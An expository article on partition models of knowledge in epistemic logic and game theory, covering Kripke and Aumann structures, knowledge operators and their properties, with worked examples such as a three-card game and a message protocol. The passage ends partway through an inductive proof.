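# Partition Models of Knowledge: Kripke Structures, Aumann Structures and What Agents Know About Each Other's Knowledge

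## Modelling knowledge with possible states

A partition model of knowledge is a mathematical description of what each member of a group knows about the world and about what the other members know. The modeller lists the possible states of the world and then, for each member, groups together the states that the member cannot tell apart. Logicians, economists and computer scientists use such models, in two notations, to study conversations, bargaining, games and computer networks.

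Much of the interest lies in knowledge about knowledge, which soon becomes hard to follow in ordinary language. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), the standard textbook on the subject, gives an example from the Watergate scandal. James McCord was one of the men who broke into the office of Lawrence O'Brien, chairman of the Democratic National Committee, and John Dean was President Nixon's legal counsel. Suppose that Dean does not know whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows of the break-in. Most people lose track of this sentence before the end, and rereading it does not help much.

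Part of the trouble is that English marks each change of perspective only by repeating a name. The word "whether" makes things worse, because it packs two claims into one: Dean considers it possible that Nixon has the knowledge in question, and Dean also considers it possible that Nixon lacks it. It is easier to build the sentence from the inside out. Write $p$ for "McCord burgled O'Brien's office", $K_N$ for "Nixon knows that" and $K_D$ for "Dean knows that". Then $K_N p$ means that Nixon knows of the burglary, $K_D K_N p$ that Dean knows this about Nixon, and $K_N K_D K_N p$ that Nixon knows this about Dean. With $\varphi$ as a short name for that last formula, $\neg$ for "not" and $\wedge$ for "and", Dean's ignorance comes out as

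$$\neg K_D\,\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg K_D \neg\varphi .$$

Dean does not know that $\varphi$ is true, and he does not know that it is false. The symbols show the scope of each "knows", but we also need an account of what $K$ means to determine whether the formula is true.

What people know about each other's knowledge matters in everyday dealings. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which Ann e-mails Bob a date for dinner. Bob reads the message that evening, so he knows the date and knows that Ann knows it. Ann has no sign that he has read it, so she does not know that he knows. If Bob replies and Ann reads the reply, she knows that he knows, but Bob cannot tell whether she has read it. Each further e-mail, once read, adds one level of knowledge about the other's knowledge but leaves its sender unsure whether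 it has been read, a problem that a phone call avoids.

### Knowing as ruling out

An idea that goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka makes these sentences tractable. Someone with incomplete information cannot tell which of several states of affairs is the actual one. She knows a fact exactly when it holds in every state compatible with her information.

Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with a man walking through San Francisco in the sun who has heard nothing about the weather in London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every state he considers possible, so he knows it is sunny there. London is sunny in some of those states and wet in others, so he does not know the weather there. If a reliable source tells him that London is sunny, he rules out the states in which it is wet and then knows that it is sunny. In this model, agents learn by eliminating possible states. In a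 poker game the states are the possible deals, and Alice comes to know that Bob holds the ace of spades once the play lets her eliminate every deal in which he does not.

The same example shows where the modeller's judgement comes in. Fagin and colleagues assume that the man does not consider it possible that he is hallucinating while rain pours down around him. If that state is added to the ones he cannot rule out, he no longer knows that it is sunny in San Francisco. The definition is demanding because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the agent's information has to rule out every possibility of error. How demanding it is depends on how many states the modeller includes. The definition refers only to the agent's information, not to reasons, justification or conscious thought.

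The same rule covers nested knowledge. The statement that Bob knows the date of the dinner is true in some states and false in others, just like a statement about the weather. Ann therefore knows that Bob knows the date if he knows it in every state she cannot rule out. She cannot rule out a state in which her e-mail is unread, so she does not know that he knows it. The Watergate formula can be evaluated the same way, one $K$ at a time, starting from the innermost.

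### States, events, relations and partitions

A small example, also from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, introduces the vocabulary. Alice and Bob, who have never met, have arranged a job interview at a coffeehouse at noon. Traffic is unpredictable. Ten minutes beforehand, each knows whether they will be on time but not whether the other will.

A *state* is one complete way things might be, as far as the model describes them. Here there are four, which we can write as pairs of digits, with Alice's digit first and 1 meaning "on time": $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The states leave out whether it is raining because that is irrelevant to the question; if it mattered, there would be eight states. States must reflect any difference in the agents' information that bears on the question. In the dinner story, for example, two states can agree on the date and differ only in whether Bob has opened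 the e-mail.

An *agent* is anything to which the modeller ascribes information. Alice and Bob are agents, and Fagin and colleagues also allow robots and even the wires and message buffers of a computer system. They grant that it may seem strange to think of a wire as knowing facts, but they find it useful.

An *event* is a set of states, and it holds at a state if the state belongs to it. The event that Alice is on time is the set $\{(1,1),(1,0)\}$, which holds at $(1,0)$ and fails at $(0,1)$. The term also covers conditions that would not ordinarily be called events, such as London being rainy or Bob not knowing that London is rainy.

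A *relation* on the states is a set of ordered pairs of states. Each agent has an *indistinguishability relation*, which links two states when the agent has the same information in both. Alice's relation links $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, since she is on time in both and has heard nothing from Bob. It does not link $(1,1)$ to $(0,1)$, because she can tell whether she is on time. The word "indistinguishable" is a little loose here, as Fagin and colleagues admit. Alice understands that $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are different states, but she lacks the information to tell which is the actual one.

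An *equivalence relation* is a relation that is reflexive (everything stands in the relation to itself), symmetric (if $s$ stands in the relation to $t$, then $t$ stands in it to $s$) and transitive (if $s$ stands in it to $t$, and $t$ to $u$, then $s$ stands in it to $u$). "Was born in the same year as" is an equivalence relation between people. "Is shorter than" is transitive but neither reflexive nor symmetric. "Lives within a mile of" is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, because Ann may live within a mile of Bob, and Bob within a mile of Carol, while Ann and Carol live nearly two miles apart. Having the same information looks much more like sharing a year of birth than like living nearby, and the standard model treats it as an equivalence relation, though some philosophers disagree.

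A *partition* is a division of all the states into sets that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Sorting people by year of birth partitions them. In the same way, Alice's *information partition* sorts the four states by what she knows at ten to twelve. It has two sets, or *cells*:

$$\{(1,1),(1,0)\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{(0,1),(0,0)\}.$$

Bob's cells are $\{(1,1),(0,1)\}$ and $\{(1,0),(0,0)\}$. If both are on time, the true state is $(1,1)$, and Alice knows only that it is in $\{(1,1),(1,0)\}$.

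The state $(0,0)$ must stay in the model even when both are on time and Alice and Bob can each rule it out. Alice considers $(1,0)$ possible, and if $(1,0)$ were the true state, Bob would be late, would have no news of her, and would consider $(0,0)$ possible. So Alice considers it possible that Bob considers it possible that both are late. Without $(0,0)$, the model would give the wrong answer about what she knows of his doubts. Fagin and colleagues make the same point about a three-card game, where the model must include deals that a player can rule out by looking at his own card.

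### "And", "or" and "not" as operations on sets

Once facts are sets of states, the small words that join sentences become operations on sets. Two facts are both true at the states that their events share, so "and" is intersection. "Or", in the sense that allows both, is union. "Not" is the complement, meaning all the states outside the event. With $A$ for "Alice is on time", $B$ for "Bob is on time" and $S$ for the set of all four states, the correspondence looks like this:

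| Sentence | Operation | States at which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is on time | $A$ | $(1,1),\ (1,0)$ |
| Bob is on time | $B$ | $(1,1),\ (0,1)$ |
| Both are on time | $A \cap B$ | $(1,1)$ |
| At least one is on time | $A \cup B$ | $(1,1),\ (1,0),\ (0,1)$ |
| Alice is late | $S \setminus A$ | $(0,1),\ (0,0)$ |
| If Alice is on time, so is Bob | $(S \setminus A) \cup B$ | $(1,1),\ (0,1),\ (0,0)$ |

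A sentence that cannot be false, such as "Bob is on time or he is not", corresponds to the whole of $S$, and a contradiction corresponds to the empty set. One fact implies another when the event for the first is a subset of the event for the second.

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Aumann (1976) defines an agent as knowing an event at a state if the event includes the whole of the agent's cell at that state. When the true state is $(1,1)$, Alice's cell is $\{(1,1),(1,0)\}$. This cell lies inside both $A$ and $A \cup B$, so she knows that she is on time and that at least one of them is. It does not lie inside $B$, so she does not know that Bob is on time.

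Knowing that at least one of two statements is true does not imply knowing either of them. Alice knows that Bob either is on time or is not, because every cell lies inside $S$, but she knows neither that he is on time nor that he is not. This distinction is easy to miss in English, but with sets one only has to check which set contains which.

### Two traditions and one model

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the English philosopher Ralph Strode had worked out a general system of rules for reasoning about knowledge by 1387. Modern study of the subject began with a 1951 paper by the logician G. H. von Wright, and Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) was the first book about it. The account of truth that logicians now use came from the logic of necessity and possibility. Rudolf Carnap proposed in the 1940s to explain necessity in terms of possible worlds, several logicians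 developed the proposal independently, and Saul Kripke gave it its present form in 1963. A Kripke structure consists of a set of states, a relation on the states for each agent, and a *valuation*, which specifies the basic sentences that are true at each state.

Hintikka did not require the relation to be an equivalence relation. *Epistemic logic* (2009), a chapter of the textbook *Modal Logics and Philosophy*, explains that he chose the system S4, in which people who know something also know that they know it, but may be unaware of their own ignorance. His possible worlds were the ones compatible with what a person knows. Later work instead related worlds in which a person has the same information, which makes the relation an equivalence relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces that reading to the computer scientist Daniel Lehmann in 1984, and treats Aumann's partitions of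 1976 as an equivalent version of it.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis argued that a convention requires *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows the convention, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, a driver who knows that red means stop is not safe unless she also knows that the other drivers know it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge* (2001), the sociologist Morris Friedell had already analysed the notion mathematically in a 1967 technical report. Aumann's four-page article gave each of two people a partition of the states of the world and defined both knowledge and common knowledge from the partitions alone, without a valuation or a formal language. Its eight references do not include Hintikka, Kripke or Lewis, so the two traditions seem to have reached nearly the same model with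 little contact.

Computer scientists needed a formal definition of knowledge because a processor in a network can act only on its local information. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990, first presented in 1984), Halpern and Moses pointed out that engineers already talked about what processors know. Engineers would argue that once the sender has an acknowledgement, it "knows" that the packet has arrived and can safely discard it. But the engineers' formal proofs left knowledge out and obscured this argument with combinatorics. Halpern and Moses put knowledge back into the proofs by defining precisely what a processor knows.

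*Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995) compares the two versions. It calls the logicians' version the logic-based approach, which uses Kripke structures and a language of formulas like the one for Dean and Nixon above. Game theorists and mathematical economists prefer the event-based approach, in which knowledge acts directly on sets of states. This approach uses what are now called Aumann structures, which have a partition for each agent and no valuation. Fagin and colleagues do not think there is a single right model of knowledge, and they expect different applications to need different models.

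This leaves several questions open. Do Kripke structures and Aumann structures always give the same answers? How can we use them to calculate what agents know about each other's knowledge, what is common knowledge, and what a group would know if its members pooled their information? Must the agents know each other's partitions, and is indistinguishability really an equivalence relation? What are partitions unable to represent, given that real people often fail to see what follows from what they know?

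## From what an agent can tell apart to a partition of states

Alice's partition at ten to twelve depended only on whether she is on time in each state. To build a partition in general, we need a rule that gives the agent's information at every state. Economists usually describe this rule as a signal. *S5 knowledge without partitions* (Samet, 2010) gives the usual account, in which the agent observes something that may depend on the state and cannot tell two states apart if she would observe the same thing in both. Samet adds that the signal is a metaphor for whatever the agent learns or knows.

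Let $\sigma(s)$ be the signal at state $s$. Each state has exactly one signal, though many states may share it. The agent's indistinguishability relation is then

$$s \sim t \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sigma(s)=\sigma(t).$$

Having the same signal is an equivalence relation because equality is one. It is reflexive because $\sigma(s)=\sigma(s)$. It is symmetric because $\sigma(s)=\sigma(t)$ implies $\sigma(t)=\sigma(s)$. It is transitive because $\sigma(s)=\sigma(t)$ and $\sigma(t)=\sigma(u)$ imply $\sigma(s)=\sigma(u)$. Transitivity can fail if the signals are only nearly equal, since a long chain of nearly equal signals can join two very different ones. Some critics of the model start from this problem.

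The relation depends only on which states produce the same signal, not on the signal's content. A Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit thermometer show different numbers, but they group the states in the same way, so their readers know the same things about the temperature. Silence also counts as a signal. Suppose a smoke alarm rings exactly when there is a fire. States in which an agent hears nothing are in different cells from states in which she hears ringing, so according to the model, when she hears nothing she knows that there is no fire.

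In distributed computing the signal is a machine's *local state*, which is whatever it has stored at that moment. The *global state* consists of all the machines' local states and the state of their environment. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) defines a machine as knowing a fact in a global state if the fact is true in every global state where the machine has the same local state.

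The textbook by Fagin and colleagues has a simple example. A sender wants to pass one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that may lose messages in either direction. The sender repeats the bit every round until an acknowledgement arrives, and the receiver keeps sending acknowledgements once it has the bit. The sender's local state is its bit, with a mark $a$ added once it has received an acknowledgement. The receiver's local state is $\lambda$ until the bit arrives, and the bit itself from then on. If we ignore the history of lost messages, there are six combinations, which we can write with the sender's local state first. The sender's cells are

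$$\{(0,\lambda),(0,0)\},\quad \{(0a,0)\},\quad \{(1,\lambda),(1,1)\},\quad \{(1a,1)\}$$

and the receiver's are

$$\{(0,\lambda),(1,\lambda)\},\quad \{(0,0),(0a,0)\},\quad \{(1,1),(1a,1)\}.$$

The sender does not know whether the bit has arrived until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver knows the bit once it arrives, but never knows whether an acknowledgement has got through.

Fagin and colleagues deliberately included only what the analysis needed in both machines' local states. Adding more to a local state can only split cells, and a machine that erases part of its memory merges cells. The relation is an equivalence relation either way. Deciding what belongs in the local state is harder with people. Fagin and colleagues ask whether a poker player's local state should include his unhappy childhood, and if so, how to describe it.

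### Relations and partitions

Equivalence relations and partitions are two ways of recording the same thing. Start with an equivalence relation $\sim$ and let $I(s)$ be the set of states that the agent cannot tell apart from $s$:

$$I(s)=\{t : s\sim t\}.$$

These sets form a partition. Every state is in at least one of them, because $s\sim s$ puts $s$ in $I(s)$. Two different sets never overlap. Suppose some state $u$ is in both $I(s)$ and $I(t)$. Then $s\sim u$ and $t\sim u$, so symmetry gives $u\sim t$ and transitivity gives $s\sim t$. If $v$ is in $I(t)$, then $t\sim v$, so transitivity gives $s\sim v$ and $v$ is in $I(s)$. The same argument with $s$ and $t$ exchanged shows that everything in $I(s)$ is in $I(t)$, so the two sets are equal.

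The proof fails for a relation that is not transitive, such as living within a mile of someone. If Ann's set contains Ann and Bob, while Bob's contains Ann, Bob and Carol, the two sets overlap without being equal.

Conversely, given a partition, let $s\sim t$ mean that $s$ and $t$ are in the same cell. This is an equivalence relation for the same reason as before, with the cell in place of the signal.

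The two conversions also undo each other, which Fagin and colleagues leave as an exercise. If we go from a relation to a partition and back, the new relation links $s$ and $t$ when $I(s)=I(t)$. If $s\sim t$ in the old relation, then $t$ is in both $I(s)$ and $I(t)$, so these cells are equal. Conversely, if $I(s)=I(t)$, then $t$ is in $I(s)$, so $s\sim t$. The old and new relations therefore agree. If we go from a partition to a relation and back, the new cell of $s$ contains exactly the states that shared a cell with $s$ in the old partition, so it is the old cell.

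There is therefore one equivalence relation for each partition. Of the $2^9=512$ relations on three states, only five are equivalence relations, because there are only five ways to divide three things into groups. We also lose no generality by starting from signals, because any equivalence relation comes from the signal whose value at $s$ is the set $I(s)$.

### The event that an agent knows something

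By Aumann's definition, the states at which an agent knows an event $e$ are those whose cells lie inside $e$. Together they make up another event, the event that the agent knows $e$:

$$K(e)=\{s : I(s)\subseteq e\}.$$

$K$ is the agent's *knowledge operator*. It takes an event and returns an event, so we can apply $K$ or another agent's operator to the result.

Equivalently, $K(e)$ is the union of all the cells that lie inside $e$. If $s$ is in $K(e)$, then its cell lies inside $e$. Every other state in that cell has the same cell, so it is in $K(e)$ too. Each cell is therefore either entirely inside $K(e)$ or entirely outside it.

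Pacuit and Parikh (2007) list the main properties of this operator in *Introduction to Formal Epistemology*. In the table, $\neg e$ is the complement of $e$.

| Property | In symbols | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | $K(e)\subseteq e$ | Each state is in its own cell |
| Monotonicity | If $e\subseteq f$, then $K(e)\subseteq K(f)$ | A cell inside $e$ is also inside $f$ |
| Intersection | $K(e\cap f)=K(e)\cap K(f)$ | A cell is inside both events exactly when it is inside their overlap |
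| Positive introspection | $K(e)\subseteq K(K(e))$ | $K(e)$ is a union of cells |
| Negative introspection | $\neg K(e)\subseteq K(\neg K(e))$ | What remains after removing whole cells is a union of cells |
| Consistency | $K(\varnothing)=\varnothing$ | No cell is empty |

Truth means that nobody knows anything false. Monotonicity means that an agent who knows something also knows whatever follows from it, which is a demanding assumption for people. Positive introspection means that an agent who knows something knows that she knows it. Negative introspection means that an agent who does not know something knows that she does not know it. Both introspection properties depend on $K$ leaving a union of cells unchanged.

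### The three-card game

The card game of Fagin and colleagues illustrates this. There are three cards, $A$, $B$ and $C$. Two players get one each, and the third card stays face down. Each player sees only their own card. A state is a deal, written as two letters with player 1's card first. The six possible deals are $AB$, $AC$, $BA$, $BC$, $CA$ and $CB$.

Player 1's signal is the first letter and player 2's is the second. Sorting the deals by those letters gives the two partitions:

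$$\text{Player 1:}\quad \{AB,AC\},\ \{BA,BC\},\ \{CA,CB\}$$

$$\text{Player 2:}\quad \{BA,CA\},\ \{AB,CB\},\ \{AC,BC\}$$

Written as a relation, player 1's partition is a set of twelve ordered pairs that match each deal with itself and with the other deal in its cell. We can find what the players know by checking which of their cells fit inside an event.

| Event | Deals | Player 1 knows it at | Player 2 knows it at |
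|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 holds $B$ | $AB, CB$ | none | $AB, CB$ |
| Player 2 holds $B$ or $C$ | $AB, AC, BC, CB$ | $AB, AC$ | $AB, AC, BC, CB$ |
| $C$ is face down | $AB, BA$ | none | none |
| $C$ is not face down | $AC, BC, CA, CB$ | $CA, CB$ | $AC, BC$ |

In the second row, player 1 knows that the other player has $B$ or $C$ exactly when player 1 has $A$. In the third row, no cell of either player fits inside the event, so neither player can ever know that $C$ is face down. The last row is the opposite event, that $C$ is not face down, and whoever holds $C$ knows this.

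### Five descriptions of one agent's information

*Interactive epistemology I* (Aumann 1999) gives five descriptions of an agent's information, any of which determines the others. Here they are for player 1.

1. The *knowledge function* gives the agent's information at each state. This is the signal $\sigma$ under another name. For player 1 it takes $AB$ and $AC$ to $A$, and so on.
2. The *information function* $I$ takes each state to the set of states that the agent cannot tell apart from it. For player 1, $I(AB)=\{AB,AC\}$.
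3. The information partition is the collection of those sets. Player 1 has three of them.
4. The knowledge operator $K$ takes each event to the event that the agent knows it. The six deals make $2^6=64$ events, and player 1's operator assigns a result to each one.
5. The last description is a family of events closed under complement and arbitrary union. This means that the complement of any event in the family is also in the family, and so is the union of any number of its events, even infinitely many. For player 1 the family has eight members, which are all the unions of the three cells, including the empty set.

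Pacuit and Parikh call the fifth item the agent's knowledge field. It contains every event $e$ that the agent knows whenever it happens, so that $K(e)=e$. Player 1's operator maps each of the 64 events to one of the eight events in Player 1's field.

We have already gone from the first description to the fourth. To get from the fourth to the fifth, we collect the events for which $K(e)=e$. To get from the fifth back to the partition, let $I(s)$ be the intersection of all the events in the family that contain $s$. This set is also in the family, because closure under complement and union gives closure under intersection. Suppose $t$ is in $I(s)$. If $s$ were not in $I(t)$, then $I(s)\setminus I(t)$ would be an event in the family that contains $s$ but not $t$. This is impossible, because every event in the family that contains $s$ also contains $I(s)$, and therefore $t$. So $s$ is in $I(t)$.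 Since $I(s)$ is a member of the family that contains $t$, we have $I(t)\subseteq I(s)$, and in the same way $I(s)\subseteq I(t)$. The sets $I(s)$ are therefore equal whenever they overlap, so they form a partition. Using this partition as the signal returns us to the first description, with the same grouping of states but possibly different names for the signals, as with the two thermometers.

### From the operator back to the partition

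The last step is to go directly from the fourth description, an operator $K$ on events, to the third, a partition. An operator comes from a partition if it satisfies three of the properties in the table, namely truth, monotonicity and negative introspection. According to *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree* (Samet, 1990), Michael Bacharach was the first to derive Aumann's partition from assumptions about an operator on events, in *Some extensions of a claim of Aumann in an axiomatic model of knowledge* (1985).

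Positive introspection comes first, because we can derive it and then use it. Negative introspection gives $\neg K(e)\subseteq K(\neg K(e))$. Truth, applied to the event $\neg K(e)$, gives the reverse inclusion. So the two events are equal:

$$\neg K(e)=K(\neg K(e)). \qquad (1)$$

Take complements of both sides to get $K(e)=\neg K(\neg K(e))$. The right-hand side has the form $\neg K(f)$, with $f=\neg K(e)$. Equation (1) holds for every event, so it holds for $f$, and $K$ leaves $\neg K(f)$ unchanged. Since $\neg K(f)$ is just $K(e)$, we have

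$$K(e)=K(K(e)). \qquad (2)$$

Monotonicity plays no part in this derivation, but the rest of the proof needs it.

Now define, for each state $s$,

$$I(s)=\neg K(\neg\{s\}).$$

Here $\neg\{s\}$ is the event that the true state is not $s$. So $I(s)$ contains the states at which the agent does not know that $s$ is false, meaning that she considers $s$ possible. In the card game, player 1 considers $AB$ possible at $AB$ and $AC$, so $I(AB) = \{AB, AC\}$, which is the correct cell. We have to show that these sets always form a partition, and that the partition gives back the operator we started with.

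*Each state is in its own set.* By truth, $K(\neg\{s\})\subseteq\neg\{s\}$. So $s$ is not in $K(\neg\{s\})$, which means that it is in $I(s)$.

*The agent knows $I(s)$ whenever it holds.* Equation (1), with $\neg\{s\}$ for $e$, gives $I(s)=K(I(s))$.

*If $t$ is in $I(s)$, then $s$ is in $I(t)$.* Suppose that $s$ is not in $I(t)$. Then $I(t)\subseteq\neg\{s\}$, and monotonicity gives $K(I(t))\subseteq K(\neg\{s\})$. The left side is $I(t)$ by the previous step, and the right side is the complement of $I(s)$, so $I(t)$ and $I(s)$ are disjoint. Since $t$ is in $I(t)$, it is not in $I(s)$.

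*If $t$ is in $I(s)$, then $I(t)=I(s)$.* Since $t$ is in $I(s)$, it is not in $K(\neg\{s\})$, so $K(\neg\{s\})\subseteq\neg\{t\}$. Applying $K$ to both sides leaves the left side unchanged, by equation (2), so $K(\neg\{s\})\subseteq K(\neg\{t\})$. Taking complements reverses the inclusion and gives $I(t)\subseteq I(s)$. By the previous step, $s$ is in $I(t)$, so the same argument with $s$ and $t$ exchanged gives $I(s)\subseteq I(t)$.

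If a state $u$ is in both $I(s)$ and $I(t)$, then $I(s)=I(u)=I(t)$. The sets cover all the states and never partly overlap, so they form a partition.

*The partition gives back $K$.* Suppose first that $I(s)\subseteq e$. Monotonicity gives $K(I(s))\subseteq K(e)$, and $K(I(s))$ is $I(s)$, which contains $s$. So $s$ is in $K(e)$. Now suppose $s$ is in $K(e)$, and let $t$ be any state outside $e$. Then $e\subseteq\neg\{t\}$, so $K(e)\subseteq K(\neg\{t\})$, and $s$ is in $K(\neg\{t\})$. This means $s$ is not in $I(t)$, and so $t$ is not in $I(s)$. Therefore $I(s)\subseteq e$.

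No other partition produces the same operator. If $K$ comes from a partition, a state $t$ is in $\neg K(\neg\{s\})$ exactly when the cell of $t$ contains $s$, so $\neg K(\neg\{s\})$ is the cell of $s$ in that partition.

All three assumptions are needed. An agent who "knows" every event at every state, including the impossible event, satisfies monotonicity and negative introspection but not truth, and the formula then makes every $I(s)$ empty. To see why monotonicity is needed, suppose the states are 1, 2 and 3, and $K$ leaves $\varnothing$, $\{1\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and the whole set unchanged but sends every other event to $\varnothing$. Truth and negative introspection hold, but at state 1 the agent knows that the state is 1 without knowing that it is 1 or 2. Then $I(1)=\{1\}$, while $I(2)$ contains all three states, so the two sets overlap without being equal.

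An agent without negative introspection might know there is a fire when the smoke alarm rings but conclude nothing from silence. When there is no fire, she does not know that there is a fire, and she does not know that she does not know it. If she knew that she did not know it, she could infer that the alarm is silent and that there is no fire. She considers only "fire" possible when there is a fire, but both "fire" and "no fire" possible when there is none, so the sets again overlap without being identical. Whether real knowers are more like her is disputed.

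Samet's 1990 paper derives a partition differently, using a model in which each state is a full list of the true propositions, including those about what agents know. Given truth and both kinds of introspection, an agent cannot tell two states apart exactly when she knows the same propositions in both. Her knowledge can therefore serve as the signal, so none has to be added from outside.

### When some sets of states are not events

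The proof used the event $\{s\}$ for each state $s$, so it assumed that every set of states is an event. Modellers sometimes have good reason to allow fewer events. A language with finite sentences has only countably many sentences, but an infinite set of states has uncountably many subsets, so most of the subsets correspond to no sentence. Samet showed in 2010 that the partition and the operator, which the economist John Geanakoplos had called "completely equivalent", are no longer so once some sets of states are not events.

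One of his examples uses the integers as states. The agent can find out the remainder when the true number is divided by 2, 3, or any other whole number, and everything she knows follows from finitely many of these remainders. The events are the sets we can describe with finitely many remainders, the set of positive numbers, and their combinations. All three assumptions about $K$ hold.

Suppose the true number is 7. The agent knows its remainder for every divisor: it is odd, it leaves 1 when divided by 3, and so on. Only 7 has all of these remainders. If a partition described her knowledge, the cell containing 7 would lie inside every event she knows, so it would be $\{7\}$, and she would know that the number is positive. But any finite collection of remainders also fits infinitely many negative numbers, so she does not know that it is positive, and no partition describes her knowledge. The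 formula for $I(s)$ does not help, since $\{7\}$ is not an event here.

This cannot happen if there are only finitely many events, or if every set of states is an event. Samet also proves that for each such example there is a model over a different set of states that has the same structure of events and knowledge and does come from a partition. The problem therefore depends on how the states and events fit together, and no further condition on the operator alone would remove it.

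Even in a partition model, an event $e$ can have a probability while the event that the agent knows $e$ has none. Probabilities are assigned only to measurable sets of states, and Green (2010), in *Events Concerning Knowledge*, points out that $K$ can take a measurable event to one that is not measurable. This can happen only when the partition has uncountably many cells. Green shows that it does not happen if the partition comes from a signal that is a measurable function from states to the agent's possible types.

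## Translating between Kripke structures and Aumann structures

So far we have treated an agent's knowledge as an operation on sets of states. Logicians instead start with sentences such as $K_1p$, "agent 1 knows that $p$", and use a Kripke structure to determine the states where each sentence is true. We will define both kinds of structure in full, then translate each into the other and check whether anything is lost.

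### Kripke structures and truth

The language begins with *basic sentences* $p, q, \dots$, which stand for facts such as "it is sunny in San Francisco". If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are sentences, then so are $\neg\varphi$, $\varphi\wedge\psi$ and, for each agent $i$, $K_i\varphi$. We build every sentence from basic ones by repeating these steps finitely many times. We write $\varphi\vee\psi$ ("$\varphi$ or $\psi$") for $\neg(\neg\varphi\wedge\neg\psi)$, and $\varphi\Rightarrow\psi$ ("if $\varphi$ then $\psi$") for $\neg\varphi\vee\psi$.

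A Kripke structure for $n$ agents is a list

$$M=(S,\sim_1,\dots,\sim_n,V).$$

Here $S$ is a nonempty set of states, $\sim_i$ is agent $i$'s indistinguishability relation, and $V$ is the valuation, which assigns to each basic sentence $p$ the set $V(p)$ of states at which $p$ is true. In general the relations can be of any kind, but here they are all equivalence relations. We write $M,s\models\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is true at state $s$ of $M$", and define it by four clauses:

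- $M,s\models p$ if and only if $s$ is in $V(p)$, for a basic sentence $p$.
- $M,s\models\neg\varphi$ if and only if $\varphi$ is not true at $s$.
- $M,s\models\varphi\wedge\psi$ if and only if $M,s\models\varphi$ and $M,s\models\psi$.
- $M,s\models K_i\varphi$ if and only if $M,t\models\varphi$ for every state $t$ with $s\sim_i t$.

The last clause is Hintikka's idea in symbols, and it is the only one that depends on states other than $s$. The definition is not circular, because $\varphi$ is shorter than $K_i\varphi$, so we always eventually reach basic sentences.

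### States that agree on every basic fact

A small structure from Fagin and colleagues has three states $s$, $t$ and $u$, two agents, and one basic sentence $p$, which is true at $s$ and $u$ and false at $t$. Agent 1 cannot tell $s$ from $t$, and agent 2 cannot tell $s$ from $u$. The cells are therefore

$$\text{Agent 1:}\quad \{s,t\},\ \{u\}\qquad\qquad \text{Agent 2:}\quad \{s,u\},\ \{t\}.$$

For example, let $p$ mean that it is sunny in San Francisco. Agent 2 is there and sees the weather. On sunny days a friend sends agent 1 a message, which may get lost. At $u$ the message has arrived, at $s$ it has been lost, and at $t$ it is not sunny, so the friend has sent no message. Agent 1 has heard nothing at either $s$ or $t$. Agent 2 sees the sun at both $s$ and $u$ but does not know whether the message arrived.

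Take $s$ as the true state. Agent 1 does not know that it is sunny, because he considers $t$ possible. Agent 2 does know. Agent 1 also knows that agent 2 knows *whether* it is sunny, since she knows that it is at $s$ and that it is not at $t$. Agent 2 is in a worse position to judge agent 1. She considers $u$ possible, and there he knows that it is sunny, so she does not know that he is ignorant. In symbols,

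$$M,s\models p\wedge\neg K_1p\wedge K_2p\wedge K_1(K_2p\vee K_2\neg p)\wedge\neg K_2\neg K_1p.$$

The states $s$ and $u$ agree on $p$, the only basic fact in the structure, but they are not duplicates, because what is true at a state depends on the relations as well as the valuation. Agent 1 knows $p$ at $u$ but not at $s$. If we delete $u$, agent 2's cell at $s$ shrinks to $\{s\}$, and she then knows that agent 1 does not know $p$, which she did not know before. Merging $s$ and $u$ into one state would not work either, because agent 1 cannot distinguish $s$ from $t$ but can distinguish $u$ from $t$.

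### From a Kripke structure to an Aumann structure

An Aumann structure for $n$ agents is a list

$$A=(S,\mathcal P_1,\dots,\mathcal P_n)$$

with a set of states and an information partition $\mathcal P_i$ for each agent, but no valuation and no language. Any subset of $S$ is an event. As before, agent $i$'s knowledge operator $\mathsf K_i$ takes an event $e$ to the set of states $s$ whose cell $I_i(s)$ lies inside $e$.

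The translation has to connect the upright $\mathsf K_i$, a function from events to events, with the slanted $K_i$, a symbol inside a sentence.

Given a Kripke structure $M$, we keep its states and replace each relation $\sim_i$ by the partition into sets $I_i(s)=\{t : s\sim_i t\}$, as in the previous section. This produces an Aumann structure. We then assign an event $\mathrm{ev}(\varphi)$ to each sentence, starting with the basic ones:

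$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{ev}(p)&=V(p)\\
\mathrm{ev}(\neg\psi)&=S\setminus\mathrm{ev}(\psi)\\
\mathrm{ev}(\psi\wedge\chi)&=\mathrm{ev}(\psi)\cap\mathrm{ev}(\chi)\\
\mathrm{ev}(K_i\psi)&=\mathsf K_i(\mathrm{ev}(\psi)).
\end{aligned}$$

In the weather example this gives the following events.

| Sentence | Event |
|---|---|
| $p$ | $\{s,u\}$ |
| $K_1p$ | $\{u\}$ |
| $K_2p$ | $\{s,u\}$ |
| $K_1(K_2p\vee K_2\neg p)$ | $\{s,t,u\}$ |
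| $K_2\neg K_1p$ | $\{t\}$ |

The long sentence that we found to be true at $s$ has the event $\{s\}$, so it is true nowhere else.

**Proposition.** For every sentence $\varphi$ and every state $s$, $\varphi$ is true at $s$ in $M$ if and only if $s$ is in $\mathrm{ev}(\varphi)$.

Fagin and colleagues state this and leave the proof as an exercise. The proof is by induction on the structure of the sentence. We show that the claim holds for basic sentences, and that if it holds at every state for the parts of a sentence, it holds at every state for the whole.

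*Basic sentences.* Both sides mean that $s$ is in $V(p)$.

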